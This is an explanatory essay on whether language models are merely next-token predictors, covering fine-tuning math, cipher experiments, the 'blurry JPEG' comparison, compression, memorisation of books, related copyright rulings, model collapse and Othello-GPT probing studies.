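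One reader replied below the essay that models at every stage are next-token predictors. Fine-tuning shifts the probabilities, the reader wrote, but nearly all the information is already in the pretrained model. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the first half of this reply a mathematical form. Developers often reward a model for good responses while penalising it for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. The ideal result of such training is

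π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

where π_ref is the probability that the model gave to response y after prompt x before this stage, r is the reward for that response, and β sets how firmly the training holds the model to its old habits. Suppose a model gives a bad answer with probability 0.9 and a good one with probability 0.1, and the rewards are 0 and 1. With β at 0.25, the good answer's probability rises to 0.86. The outcome is still a set of probabilities over text, so the reader is right about the mechanism. But an answer that used to be rare is now the usual one, and for anyone who wants to know what the model can do, that is a big difference.

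*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* also supports Bender's point that a likely next word needn't make a true sentence. A phone that suggests "fine" after "I'm" has no information about how its owner feels.

### The word "just"

"It just predicts the next token" describes a task, but not how well a system performs it or by what means. The table of restaurant queries in Jurafsky and Martin's textbook predicts the next word. The people who played Shannon's guessing game predicted the next letter, and they could use everything they knew. Even a chess program that printed its moves as text would fit the description, however well or badly it played, since it would give a probability of 1 to the characters of the move it had calculated.

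Piper asked a chatbot for grammatical English that was very hard to predict, and it produced some. She asks how a model could do this if it could only produce the likeliest text. A sceptic can answer that strange text is what one should expect after a request for it. This preserves the claim that the model predicts, but "prediction" now covers anything a user might ask for, so the claim no longer rules anything out.

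The phrase also suggests that a model works out each word at the last moment. *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* (boristhebrave, 2026) explains why training doesn't lead to this. The network processes every token in a passage, often tens of thousands, and each prediction can draw on the processing of all the tokens before it. When training adjusts the network to improve one prediction, it also changes the calculations at earlier tokens, so the calculations at each token come to help with all the predictions that follow. Researchers have found a model preparing a rhyme before writing the line that leads up to it.

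Commenters told Piper that instruction training only adds layers on top of a predictor. In Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), Alexander replies that they confuse the process that shaped a system with what the system does. Evolution selected human beings for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a sum isn't thinking about either. According to a theory in neuroscience called predictive coding, the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and adjusts itself when the prediction is wrong. A child may learn addition partly because it is the best way to predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". Someone who has learned addition does the arithmetic without feeling that they are predicting anything. Alexander argues that predicting tokens shaped the language model in the same way, but the methods it acquired needn't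 resemble guessing at tokens.

A sceptic can accept the distinction and still reject the parallel. Predictive coding is a theory, and Alexander calls the analogy very close but not exact. A brain predicts what will happen when its own body moves through the world, while a language model is pretrained on text that people have already written. Bender and Koller would say this is the difference that matters. Alexander mentions the contrast between tokens and sense data but leaves it for a later essay. His argument also shows only that being shaped by prediction doesn't rule out thinking. Training on prediction could equally have produced a bundle of shortcuts.

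### Whether good prediction requires understanding

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, agrees that language models predict the next word. But he argues that a system has to understand a text to predict its next word very accurately.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, illustrates the idea with a detective novel. On the last page, the detective is about to name the murderer, and the model has to predict the name. To get it right from the clues, the model must have kept track of the suspects, their alibis and their motives.

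But the model may also get the name right because it has read reviews that give away the ending, or because it has picked up that the culprit in such books is rarely the obvious suspect. Pretraining also does little to push a model towards solving this particular case. If the probability of the right name rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the loss on that token falls by about 2.2, which is only about 0.00002 per token when averaged over a novel of 100,000 tokens. A defender of Sutskever can reply that keeping track of who was where and who knows what also improves predictions in many other places, such as court reports, dialogue and the earlier chapters of the same novel.

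Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, adds that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. For example, someone making a web page that lists numbers followed by their two prime factors can pick 59 and 61, multiply them, and write down 3,599, 59, 61. A model reads 3,599 first and has to find the factors, which becomes extremely difficult when the primes are large. Similarly, scientists writing a paper only have to report what happened, while a model has to predict it. Yudkowsky concludes that training on human writing doesn't limit a model to human intelligence.

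AGI Friday has a medical version, which it credits to Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares. Doctors write case notes on a new disease they don't understand. They record that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later developed a fever. A weak model can guess "fever" because the word often appears near "cough". But to keep improving its predictions about such patients, a model would eventually need something like a theory of the disease, which the doctors never had.

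Sceptics reply to Hinton, Sutskever and Yudkowsky that the difficulty of a task doesn't show that the model has solved it. Yudkowsky himself didn't expect GPT models to factor large numbers. A model can predict the layout of that web page perfectly but only guess at the digits, and incur a loss on them. One response to Yudkowsky compared this with a game of rock-paper-scissors in which a player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, but a player who wins a third of the games may only be guessing.

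This reply works well against Hinton's argument when someone uses that argument to show that present models understand what they read. It is weaker against Yudkowsky's argument, which is about how capable prediction could make a system. Researchers have to test a particular model to find out how capable prediction has made it.

### How much counting explains

If "autocomplete" means looking up which word usually comes next, one can measure how much of a model's behaviour it explains. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, trained small language models on simple children's stories written by GPT-4, then compared their predictions with rules based on counts from the same stories.

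An ordinary n-gram rule looks up the last few words. Nguyen's rules can also drop a word or let any word take its place. After "the tired dog", one rule counts what followed all three words in the training stories. Another counts what followed "the dog", and a third counts what followed "the" and "dog" with any word between them. With up to seven tokens of context, there are 378 such rules.

For each token, Nguyen found the rule whose probabilities came closest to the model's and checked whether the rule and the model had the same top prediction. They agreed on 79% of tokens in stories that the model hadn't seen, and on 68% for a larger model trained on Wikipedia. These figures overstate how well the rules predict the model's output, because Nguyen selected the best rule for each token after seeing the model's prediction. He also tried a single fixed rule, which uses the longest run of preceding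 tokens, up to seven, that occurs in the training data. It matched the model only 57% of the time on the stories and 44% on Wikipedia.

With enough rules, one will match by luck. Nguyen points out that a set with one rule for every word in the vocabulary, each always predicting its own word, would score 100%. He therefore also measured the distance between the rule's full set of probabilities and the model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the stories, the average distance fell from 0.74 with one token of context to 0.27 with seven, so the longer rules described the model better. Early in training, the model's predictions moved towards the simplest rules, but later they moved away from those and kept getting closer to rules with six or seven tokens of context.

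The comparison has some truth for small models and simple prose, where the model's most likely next word is usually one that a rule based on word counts would also predict. But even at 79% agreement, about four tokens in a twenty-token sentence match no rule. Nguyen also stresses that his rules describe the predictions without explaining them, since the method gives no way to know beforehand which of the 378 rules to use. His largest model had 1.4 billion parameters, less than a two-hundredth of the number in the largest Llama 3.1 model. He considers it clear that leading models go well beyond such rules, and gives the example of a request for a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics.

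These networks don't even seem especially good at counting. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) tested transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, on artificial languages generated by n-gram models. When the probabilities in those languages were arbitrary, plain counting methods outperformed the transformers.

### Embers of autoregression

A different test looks for signs of next-token prediction in tasks where probability should make no difference. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, used a simple cipher called rot-13, which moves every letter thirteen places along the alphabet. "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". Each coded message has exactly one solution, and the same procedure decodes all of them. ("Autoregression" is the technical term for predicting each word from the ones before it.)

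McCoy and colleagues started with 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length, which gave "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" Then they shuffled each new sentence to get, for example, "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences correctly but only 13% of the shuffled ones.

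GPT-4 changed the odd name "Annathon" to "Annabeth". It also wrongly decoded a message whose letters had been shifted twelve places, a shift more than a hundred times rarer online than thirteen. The correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", but GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

McCoy and colleagues explain the effect with Bayes' rule:

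P(answer | message) ∝ P(message | answer) × P(answer)

The first term on the right measures how well a possible answer fits the coded message. The second measures how likely that answer is as a piece of text. For a perfect decoder, every wrong answer has a first term of zero, so the second makes no difference. An imperfect decoder leaves several answers possible, which gives likelier text an advantage. If the correct but peculiar sentence fits the message ten times better than a familiar wrong one, but the familiar one is a hundred times likelier as English, the wrong answer scores ten times higher. McCoy and colleagues claim only that the network should behave as if it carried out this calculation, not that it does so.

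The journal version, which McCoy and colleagues published in 2024, covers five models and eleven tasks. GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53% of the time when it was an unlikely one. Accuracy also depended on how common the task was. GPT-4 correctly answered 622.4 when asked to multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, which is the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

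These experiments support the autocomplete comparison better than Marcus's prompts do, because McCoy and colleagues first worked out from next-word prediction which examples should be harder, then found that they were. They claim only that these examples are harder, not impossible. They mostly used prompts that simply asked for an answer, and they note that asking a model to work step by step can raise its accuracy considerably.

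The results also count against the word "just". Presumably nobody had ever written the shuffled sentences, so GPT-4 couldn't have decoded the 13% it got right by recalling familiar sentences. It must have had some way of decoding new messages, even if that partly relied on having seen common words in code. Its tendency to produce likely text often interfered with the decoding.

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, to find out whether training for reasoning removes the effect. On the cipher, o1's accuracy ranged from 92% for the most likely answers to 47% for the least likely. Its worst result was close to GPT-4's best, but it still did worse when the answer was less likely. Across all four tasks in this part of the study, o1 also tended to write longer hidden reasoning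 when the answer was unlikely.

The rarity of the task mattered much less for o1 than before. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9% accuracy, against 100% for first letters, although the rarer task took far more working. The gap was larger on harder examples. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 sorted the list into alphabetical order much more accurately than into reverse alphabetical order. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model may drift towards likely text while it writes its working, or may favour working that leads to a plausible answer. They propose giving models tools that don't depend on probability, such as the ability to run code. A short program can perfectly decode any message in a shift cipher.

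Later cipher tests used different models and messages. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, got at most 36% of messages exactly right with a shift of twelve. In one example it wrote out each letter's shift and decoded the message correctly, but it made mistakes when it encoded a message without writing out the steps. *CipherBank* (2025) reports that every model tested made many errors with names in two harder ciphers. This fits the pattern, since an unfamiliar name is hard to guess from the rest of a message.

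By 2026 the original cipher had become easy for models, at least with ordinary sentences. *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?* (Sweigart, 2026) found that even fast models that don't write out long reasoning could read a rot-13 message asking whether they understood it. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception, because its safety filter paused the chat. The message was plain English in the most common shift cipher, which is where McCoy and colleagues would expect a model to do best. An improbable message, such as the jungle of climbing dogs, would be a harder test.

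## The blurry JPEG

*ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, an essay by the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, appeared in the *New Yorker* in February 2023, ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It suggests that a trained language model holds a copy of the web that has lost most of its detail, like a photograph compressed too far. This comparison describes what the model contains, whereas "autocomplete" describes how it writes. Researchers can test Chiang's comparison more exactly than the parrot or autocomplete, because engineers measure information in bits.

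### Three rooms, one number

Chiang begins with an incident from 2013, when workers at a German construction company photocopied the floor plan of a house. The original gave the areas of the three rooms as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy gave all three as 14.13. The Xerox copier scanned each page and compressed the scan before printing it. To save space, it stored only one of any set of similar-looking patches in the image. The three labels were similar enough that it stored only 14.13 and printed it three times.

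Lossless compression, as in a ZIP file, allows the original to be recovered exactly. Lossy compression, which JPEG uses for photographs, saves more space by permanently discarding detail. A photograph compressed too much looks blurry, so people know not to trust the fine detail. The labels on the floor plan, however, were sharp, so only someone with the original could tell that they were wrong.

Chiang then asks his readers to imagine that they are about to lose the internet forever. They want to save the web on a private server, but it has only one per cent of the space they need, and lossless compression can't shrink text that far. So they write a program that stores statistical regularities in the text instead of the text itself, and add an interface that answers questions. Nobody could look up an exact quotation, but the server would give the gist of most things. Chiang thinks ChatGPT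 is much like this server. The blur is hard to notice because the answers are in fluent sentences.

Chiang regards a chatbot's invented facts as compression artefacts, like the false 14.13s. If a system reconstructs text after discarding 99% of it, he writes, we should expect much of the result to be fabricated. He explains ChatGPT's imitations of style by comparing them to how an image program can fill in a lost pixel with the average of its neighbours. When someone asks ChatGPT to describe losing a sock in the dryer in the style of the Declaration of Independence, Chiang thinks it treats the subject and the style as two points and generates the text that would lie between them.

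Chiang also uses the comparison to explain why people think the model understands. With words, he writes, "lossy compression looks smarter than lossless compression". A student who explains the textbook in her own words seems to have learned something, which reciting it wouldn't show. ChatGPT rephrases because it can't quote, and readers give it the same credit they would give that student.

Chiang's account of invented facts explains why a model lacks many details, especially obscure ones, but not why it makes something up instead of admitting the gap. The copier had to print something in each box, whereas a chatbot can reply that it doesn't know, and developers can train it to do so more often. The 99% figure is also an assumption of the thought experiment, not a measurement of ChatGPT.

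### A calculator in the file

Chiang also sets out the best argument against his own view. Since 2006, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter has offered a cash prize to anyone who can losslessly compress a particular one-gigabyte piece of Wikipedia further than the previous winner did. The ZIP format reduces it to about 300 megabytes, and the record when Chiang wrote was 115. Hutter believes better compression will help create human-level AI, partly because the tightest compression requires understanding the text.

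To explain this, Chiang describes a file of a million worked sums. Any compression program could shrink the file, but the best one would work out the principles of arithmetic and store a small calculator, which could rebuild every line and also do sums that aren't in the file. In the same way, a program that had the rule that force equals mass times acceleration could leave out many words of the physics articles and fill them in later.

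Chiang doubts that language models have got this far, citing GPT-3's arithmetic. GPT-3 almost always added or subtracted two-digit numbers correctly, but with five-digit numbers it was right only 10% of the time. Few web pages contain "245 + 821", so it wasn't simply looking the answers up. Its mistakes suggested that it failed to carry the 1, although the web is full of explanations of how to do that. Chiang concludes that its statistical analysis had given it only a superficial approximation of arithmetic.

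This shows that GPT-3 had not learned a general method for arithmetic, but by Hutter's reasoning, learning one may not have improved its compression much. Such a method saves a great deal of space in a file of sums but very little in a copy of the web, where five-digit additions are rare and getting them wrong hardly changes the average loss. Later models, which began with the same kind of pretraining as GPT-3, do such sums routinely, and researchers have traced some of the internal steps by which one of them adds. The failure was therefore a limitation of a particular model, as many of Marcus's examples were, and not of what models can learn through compression.

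### The cost of a token in bits

Hutter's idea rests on an exact relationship between predicting text and compressing it. Suppose a sender and a receiver have the same language model. The sender can then encode each token at a cost of

bits = −log₂ p

This is the training loss again, with logarithms to base 2. After "So long and thanks for", the model in the textbook example gave "all" a probability of 0.44 and "that" 0.08, so sending "all" takes 1.18 bits and sending "that" takes 3.64. After "all", the word "the" has a probability of 0.77 and takes 0.38 bits. The phrase "all the" therefore takes 1.56 bits. A code that ignored the probabilities would need 2 bits to pick each word from the four possible ones, or 4 bits for the phrase.

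A computer can't store a fraction of a bit, so a method called arithmetic coding packs a whole text into one number between 0 and 1. The program divides that range among the possible first words, giving each a stretch as long as its probability. If it puts the most likely word first, "all" gets the stretch from 0 to 0.44. The program then divides this stretch among the possible next words, and "the" gets the first 77% of it, from 0 to about 0.34. Any number in that stretch stands for "all the". Binary fractions that start with the digits 00 lie between 0 and 0.25, inside the stretch, so those two digits are enough. Two bits is a little more than 1.56, but the program rounds up only once for the whole text, not at every word.

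The receiver runs the same model, finds the word whose stretch contains the number, and continues from there. A program that uses a model to write does almost the same thing, but it picks each word with a random number, so one could describe a chatbot as decompressing random digits.

A better predictor is therefore literally a better lossless compressor, since a lower loss on a text means a shorter code for it. Chiang's comparison is slightly different, because it treats the model itself as the compressed file. In arithmetic coding, the model is a tool for compressing a text into a separate, short code and recovering it exactly.

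Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, tested how good a tool such a model is. They used Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters that had learned mainly from text, to compress a gigabyte each of Wikipedia, small greyscale image patches and recorded speech. Their results give the compressed size as a percentage of the original:

| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech |
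|---|---|---|---|
| gzip (general-purpose) | 32.3% | 70.7% | 36.4% |
| PNG (for images) | 42.9% | 58.5% | 32.2% |
| FLAC (for sound) | 89.5% | 61.9% | 30.9% |
| Small network that learned only from Wikipedia | 17.0% | 215.8% | 228.2% |
| Chinchilla | 8.3% | 48.0% | 21.0% |
| Chinchilla, counting its own size | 14,008% | 14,048% | 14,021% |

(The summary at the head of the paper gives Chinchilla better figures, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech. With either pair it beats the formats that engineers designed for pictures and sound.)

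A blurry copy of the web should be little help in compressing a voice recording. The small network in the table largely fits that description, since it compresses Wikipedia well but more than doubles the size of everything else. Chinchilla must have learned something more general, and Delétang and colleagues attribute its success to picking up the patterns in each sample as it processes the sample.

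Compression alone isn't enough for understanding. FLAC compresses speech without any grasp of what the speaker means, and gzip compresses files without understanding their contents. Delétang and colleagues even used the equivalence between prediction and compression to generate new data with gzip, though the results were noisy.

The last line of the table reflects the size of the model. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, while the file it compresses is only one gigabyte. The Wikipedia text is the file Hutter chose for his prize. Chinchilla compresses it to 83 megabytes, well below the record of 115 that Chiang reported, but the prize also counts the size of the decompression program. Chinchilla had also seen Wikipedia during training. Chiang says ChatGPT is ineligible partly because such models don't reconstruct the original text exactly. A language model can do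 so with arithmetic coding, so the real obstacle is its size.

Hutter's larger idea, that compression and intelligence go together, has some support. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) compares many public models and reports that their average test scores rise almost linearly with how well they compress outside text. This is evidence about competence, but it leaves open whether a model with high scores understands what it compresses, which Chiang doubted.

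### How much fits in the parameters

We need to know how much a model's parameters can hold to judge whether they are a compressed copy of the web. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this by training small models on sequences of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token takes 11 bits to specify, so a sequence takes 704 bits. Because the sequences follow no pattern, a model can reduce that number only by memorising them.

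As Morris and colleagues added more sequences, the total a model memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at roughly 25 million bits, the information in 36,000 of the sequences. Doubling the precision of each parameter raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

The figure depends on the set-up. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) takes a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter from earlier studies. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the same approach with a different family of small models and got only about 0.8.

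Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. If 3.6 bits per parameter holds at that size, the model has room for about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits for each token it read. Even an easy word such as "the" after "thanks for all" costs 0.38 bits, so the model can't be storing more than a sliver of its training text. In terms of file size, Chiang's one per cent was generous. The model takes up about 32 gigabytes, and Morris and colleagues put the text at 7 terabytes, which makes the ratio a little under half of one per cent. (At the usual four or so characters per token, the text would come to nearer 60 terabytes, and the ratio would be smaller still.)

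Morris and colleagues then repeated the experiment with real text from the web. The models memorised collections small enough to fit within their capacity. Once a collection exceeded a model's capacity, the model memorised individual passages less and began to predict unseen text better. They mention a theory that a model without room for each passage has to share information between passages, so it learns what they have in common. This is close to Hutter's argument about the calculator. Princeton's blog post *I am, myself, a lossy compression* likewise argues that a model can generalise because it discards the quirks that a lossless format would keep.

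Chiang was right that a model discards nearly all of its training text. He treated this loss mainly as damage, but it also helps the model learn to do things that the text doesn't contain.

### Exact quotations

Chiang wrote that anyone looking for an exact sequence of words in ChatGPT would never find it. OpenAI made a similar claim in 2023, when it told the US Copyright Office that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from", according to The Atlantic's *AI's Memorization Crisis* (2026). The arithmetic above supports both claims for most text, but both were wrong for some books.

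*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. It counted a run of 50 tokens as memorised if the model would reproduce it exactly at least once in a thousand attempts. This is a strict test, because even a model that gave every correct token a probability of 90% would get 50 in a row only about once in 200 attempts, and ordinary prose is far less predictable than that. As a check, Cooper and colleagues ran the test on books that came out after the models' training, and only copyright notices and popular quotations passed.

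Most of the models had memorised hardly anything of most of the books. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, however, memorised passages covered about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and 49% of *The Alchemist*. They covered less than 1% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the writers who had sued Meta, Llama's developer. Cooper and colleagues also got the model to produce the whole Harry Potter book as one continuous text. The result scored 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and most of the differences were in formatting.

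Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor who co-wrote the study, told Understanding AI that he had expected "one or two percent" (*Meta's Llama 3.1 can recall 42 percent of the first Harry Potter*, 2025). Llama 3.1 had memorised only about 0.6% of the passages in a random sample from a collection of nearly 200,000 books, but it had memorised much more of some books.

Commercial chatbots have memorised books too. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed et al., 2026) tested four of them in August and September 2025. The Decoder's *Researchers extract up to 96% of Harry Potter word-for-word* reports that the researchers recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3. They recovered only 4% from GPT-4.1, but heise's *Autocomplete* notes that the model refused to comply, so it may have memorised more. Claude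 also produced nearly complete texts of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*.

A model can memorise whole books even though its capacity per training token is tiny. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters can store about 30 gigabytes, and a typical novel takes up less than one megabyte, so hundreds of novels would fill only a small fraction of the space. Which texts a model memorises depends largely on repetition. The seven largest models had all memorised the same two passages from *Beloved*, both famous quotations copied widely across the web. When Morris and colleagues removed duplicates from a large collection of web text, their small models reproduced training passages about as often as passages they had never seen, because the reproduced passages could be predicted without being memorised.

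Some memorised text is blurry. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports that, for one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, the measured chance of an exact copy was zero, but the chance of a copy with a few small changes was 86%. Tests that count only exact copies miss such passages, so they underestimate how much a model has stored.

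Loose matching has the opposite fault, because it can count coincidences as copying. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) criticises a paper which reported that models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. That paper's headline measure counted any match of five words or more, pooled from about a hundred times as much generated text as the book contains. A five-word phrase such as "two cups on the table" can turn up by coincidence. The usual minimum in the field is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Cooper accepts that the paper found some real copying, including passages of hundreds of words, but thinks its larger claims don't follow. He published the criticism because people planning copyright lawsuits had asked him about the paper.

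### Munich and London

In November 2025, two European courts ruled a week apart on whether a model contains the works it was trained on, and they reached opposite conclusions.

In the London case, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. By the time of the trial, Getty accepted that there was no evidence of training in the United Kingdom. It had dropped its claims about training and about the pictures the model produced, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. The main remaining copyright question was whether the model itself was an "infringing copy". The judge, Joanna Smith, ruled on November 4 that it was not. The law firm Wiggin (2025) quotes her finding that the model "does not store any of those Copyright Works" and that its parameters are "purely the product of the patterns and features"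 from training.

In the Munich case, GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of song lyrics by nine well-known authors (Taylor Wessing, *Regional Court of Munich I*, 2025). The court compared ChatGPT's answers with the lyrics in the training data. It found the lyrics too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence (PwC, *LG München*). On November 11 it ruled that OpenAI had reproduced the lyrics both by memorising them in the model and by delivering them to users (Meese, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, 2025). The Atlantic reports that the judge compared the model to MP3 and JPEG files.

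The courts disagreed partly because the claimants argued different things. Getty argued mainly that the model became an infringing copy while it was being made, whatever it ended up containing. GEMA showed the court particular lyrics that the model had reproduced. Both courts also described the models in general terms that the memorisation studies don't support. It would be false to say that Llama 3.1 stores none of the works it learned from, because it memorised at least part of Harry Potter, and a model that has memorised one song may have kept nothing of another. Hogan Lovells lists an appeal as pending in the London case, and its summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the Munich case as pending before a higher court.

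Some people in the industry had already used the compression comparison. In 2022 Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, said in a podcast that the company had taken 100,000 gigabytes of images and "compressed it to a two-gigabyte file" that could re-create any of them. The Atlantic quotes this remark to argue that such systems don't learn at all but store information and retrieve it. But Mostaque was exaggerating. A file 50,000 times smaller than the original images has no room for all of them, although a researcher showed The Atlantic near-exact copies of several dozen.

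Lemley, who has represented Stability AI and Meta in such lawsuits, told The Atlantic that he wasn't sure whether a model "contains" a book or holds instructions for making a copy on request. The distinction may matter legally, but it is hard to draw for any compressed file. A ZIP archive of a novel has no readable sentences in it either, only the data a program needs to rebuild them.

In *The Fallacy of Compression*, the legal scholar Matthew Sag replies to both The Atlantic and Chiang. He grants that "compression" is technically accurate but thinks the word misleads anyone who associates it with JPEGs and MP3s. Those formats use preset rules to discard the same kinds of detail from every file, and people treat the result as equivalent to the original. Memorisation in a language model is uneven and hard to predict, so finding one memorised work doesn't show that the model has kept the others.

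The figures for individual books support Sag's view. If Llama 3.1 were a JPEG of a library, a few books would be sharp enough to read from cover to cover, and most would be a blur. The figures also count against the idea that a model must either learn or store, because the same model has stored Harry Potter almost word for word and can also write a passable paragraph about a book that doesn't exist.

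### Copies of copies

Chiang proposed a way to test his comparison. Repeatedly saving a JPEG degrades it, because each save loses more information. If ChatGPT's text is a blurry copy of the web, training a new model on it should do similar damage. Chiang therefore predicted that OpenAI would make every effort to keep such text out of the training data for GPT-4. If companies were willing to train new models on generated text, that would be a reason to trust its quality. Once models produced output as good as their input, he wrote, the comparison would "no longer be applicable". He suspected this would take a major breakthrough.

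OpenAI has not published what went into GPT-4, so outsiders can't check the prediction. But researchers soon found the damage that Chiang expected. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained the next model on its output, and repeated this for several generations. The text got steadily worse, an effect they call model collapse. By the ninth generation, a passage that began with medieval church architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

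Rare things disappear first when models learn from the output of earlier models. Suppose a word makes up one in a thousand words of the original text, and each new model learns from a sample of a thousand words written by the last one. The chance that the sample doesn't contain the word is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the new model only counts words, it will then give that word a probability of zero, and no later model will produce it. A neural network wouldn't set the probability to exactly zero, but its errors accumulate in the same direction.

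The result depended on throwing the old text away. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of the original data in each generation, the decline was much smaller. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) trained each generation on the original text plus the output of all the earlier models. In a simple, exactly solvable statistical model, they showed that replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, so after ten it is ten times as large. If the data accumulate, the error never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times its starting value. Their experiments with small language models showed the same contrast.

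Accumulation is also closer to what happens on the web, where new pages don't replace old ones. But accumulation doesn't make generated text harmless. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob et al., 2024) found in a theoretical analysis that even one per cent of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows.

In all of these studies, each model learns from whatever the previous one happened to write, but developers who deliberately train on generated text select it more carefully. According to Microsoft's technical report on Phi-4 (2024), more than half of the model's training mix was text that other models had written or rewritten. Phi-4 outperformed GPT-4o, the model it learned from, on tests of graduate-level science and competition mathematics. Moonshot AI's report on Kimi K2 (2025) describes using a model to reword factual passages. Training once on each of ten rewordings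 taught a model more facts than training ten times on the original. Chiang thought models paraphrase because they have lost the original, but here paraphrases were better training material than repetitions of the original.

Meta's experience with Llama 3.1 (2024) shows why selection matters. Smaller versions improved when trained on programming examples from the largest one. Training the largest version on its own output didn't help, and sometimes made it worse, until Meta began running the generated programs and using the results to correct them. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers applies the same principle. Companies also train smaller models on the written working of reasoning models.

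Judged by what companies are willing to do, models passed Chiang's test within about two years. A defender of the comparison could reply that the improvement comes from outside the model, because programs that run code or check answers supply information the model didn't have, as do the people who choose which passages to reword. This is correct, and it explains why training on unselected output still damages models. But it also shows a difference between the two, since a model can try things out and be improved by checking the results, which isn't possible with a JPEG.

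The comparison works better for facts that can't be inferred from the rest of the text. A model that hasn't retained the area of a room in a German house can't recover the figure by writing more about the house. But if the floor plan also gives the lengths of the walls, a model that can multiply can work out the missing figure, 21.11.

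## What researchers find inside the models

A model can't work out the missing area of a room from the lengths of its walls just by remembering how sentences about floor plans usually run. Many critics doubt that language models have anything more than this kind of memory. Bender and colleagues wrote that generated text has no model of the world behind it, and Chiang compared ChatGPT to a store of statistical regularities from the web. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) use the term "surface statistics" for what such critics have in mind, a long list of correlations with no representation of whatever produced the text. The alternative is that the model makes predictions using a world model, an internal representation of the situation the text describes.

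Good answers alone don't show which of these a model has. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a variant of Connect Four. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the grid is full. A program that picks columns at random, without keeping track of the discs, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Researchers have to look inside a network to find out whether it keeps track of anything.

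### Probes and interventions

As a network processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small separate program that learns to read a particular fact from those numbers. To test whether a model keeps track of a character's location in a story, researchers can record the activations for thousands of stories, give the probe the right location for most of them, and test it on the rest.

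A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the result can mislead. A powerful probe might compute the character's location itself from traces of the words, so researchers also train a probe on a network with random parameters and compare the results. The network may also carry information that doesn't affect its output. To test for this, researchers change the activations to what they would be if the character were in the kitchen instead of the garden, let the network continue, and check whether its text now fits the kitchen.

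### Othello-GPT

Li and colleagues used both methods on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A player has to know the current colours of the discs to tell which moves are legal.

Li and colleagues trained a small network, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, which start with discs on them. Nobody gave the network the rules, and nothing in its input indicated that there was a board or that C4 is next to B4. One version learned from championship games and another from 20 million games of random legal moves.

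After training on the random games, the network made an illegal move its top prediction only 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it (a quarter of all possible games), and trained the network again. It still predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time in games it had never seen.

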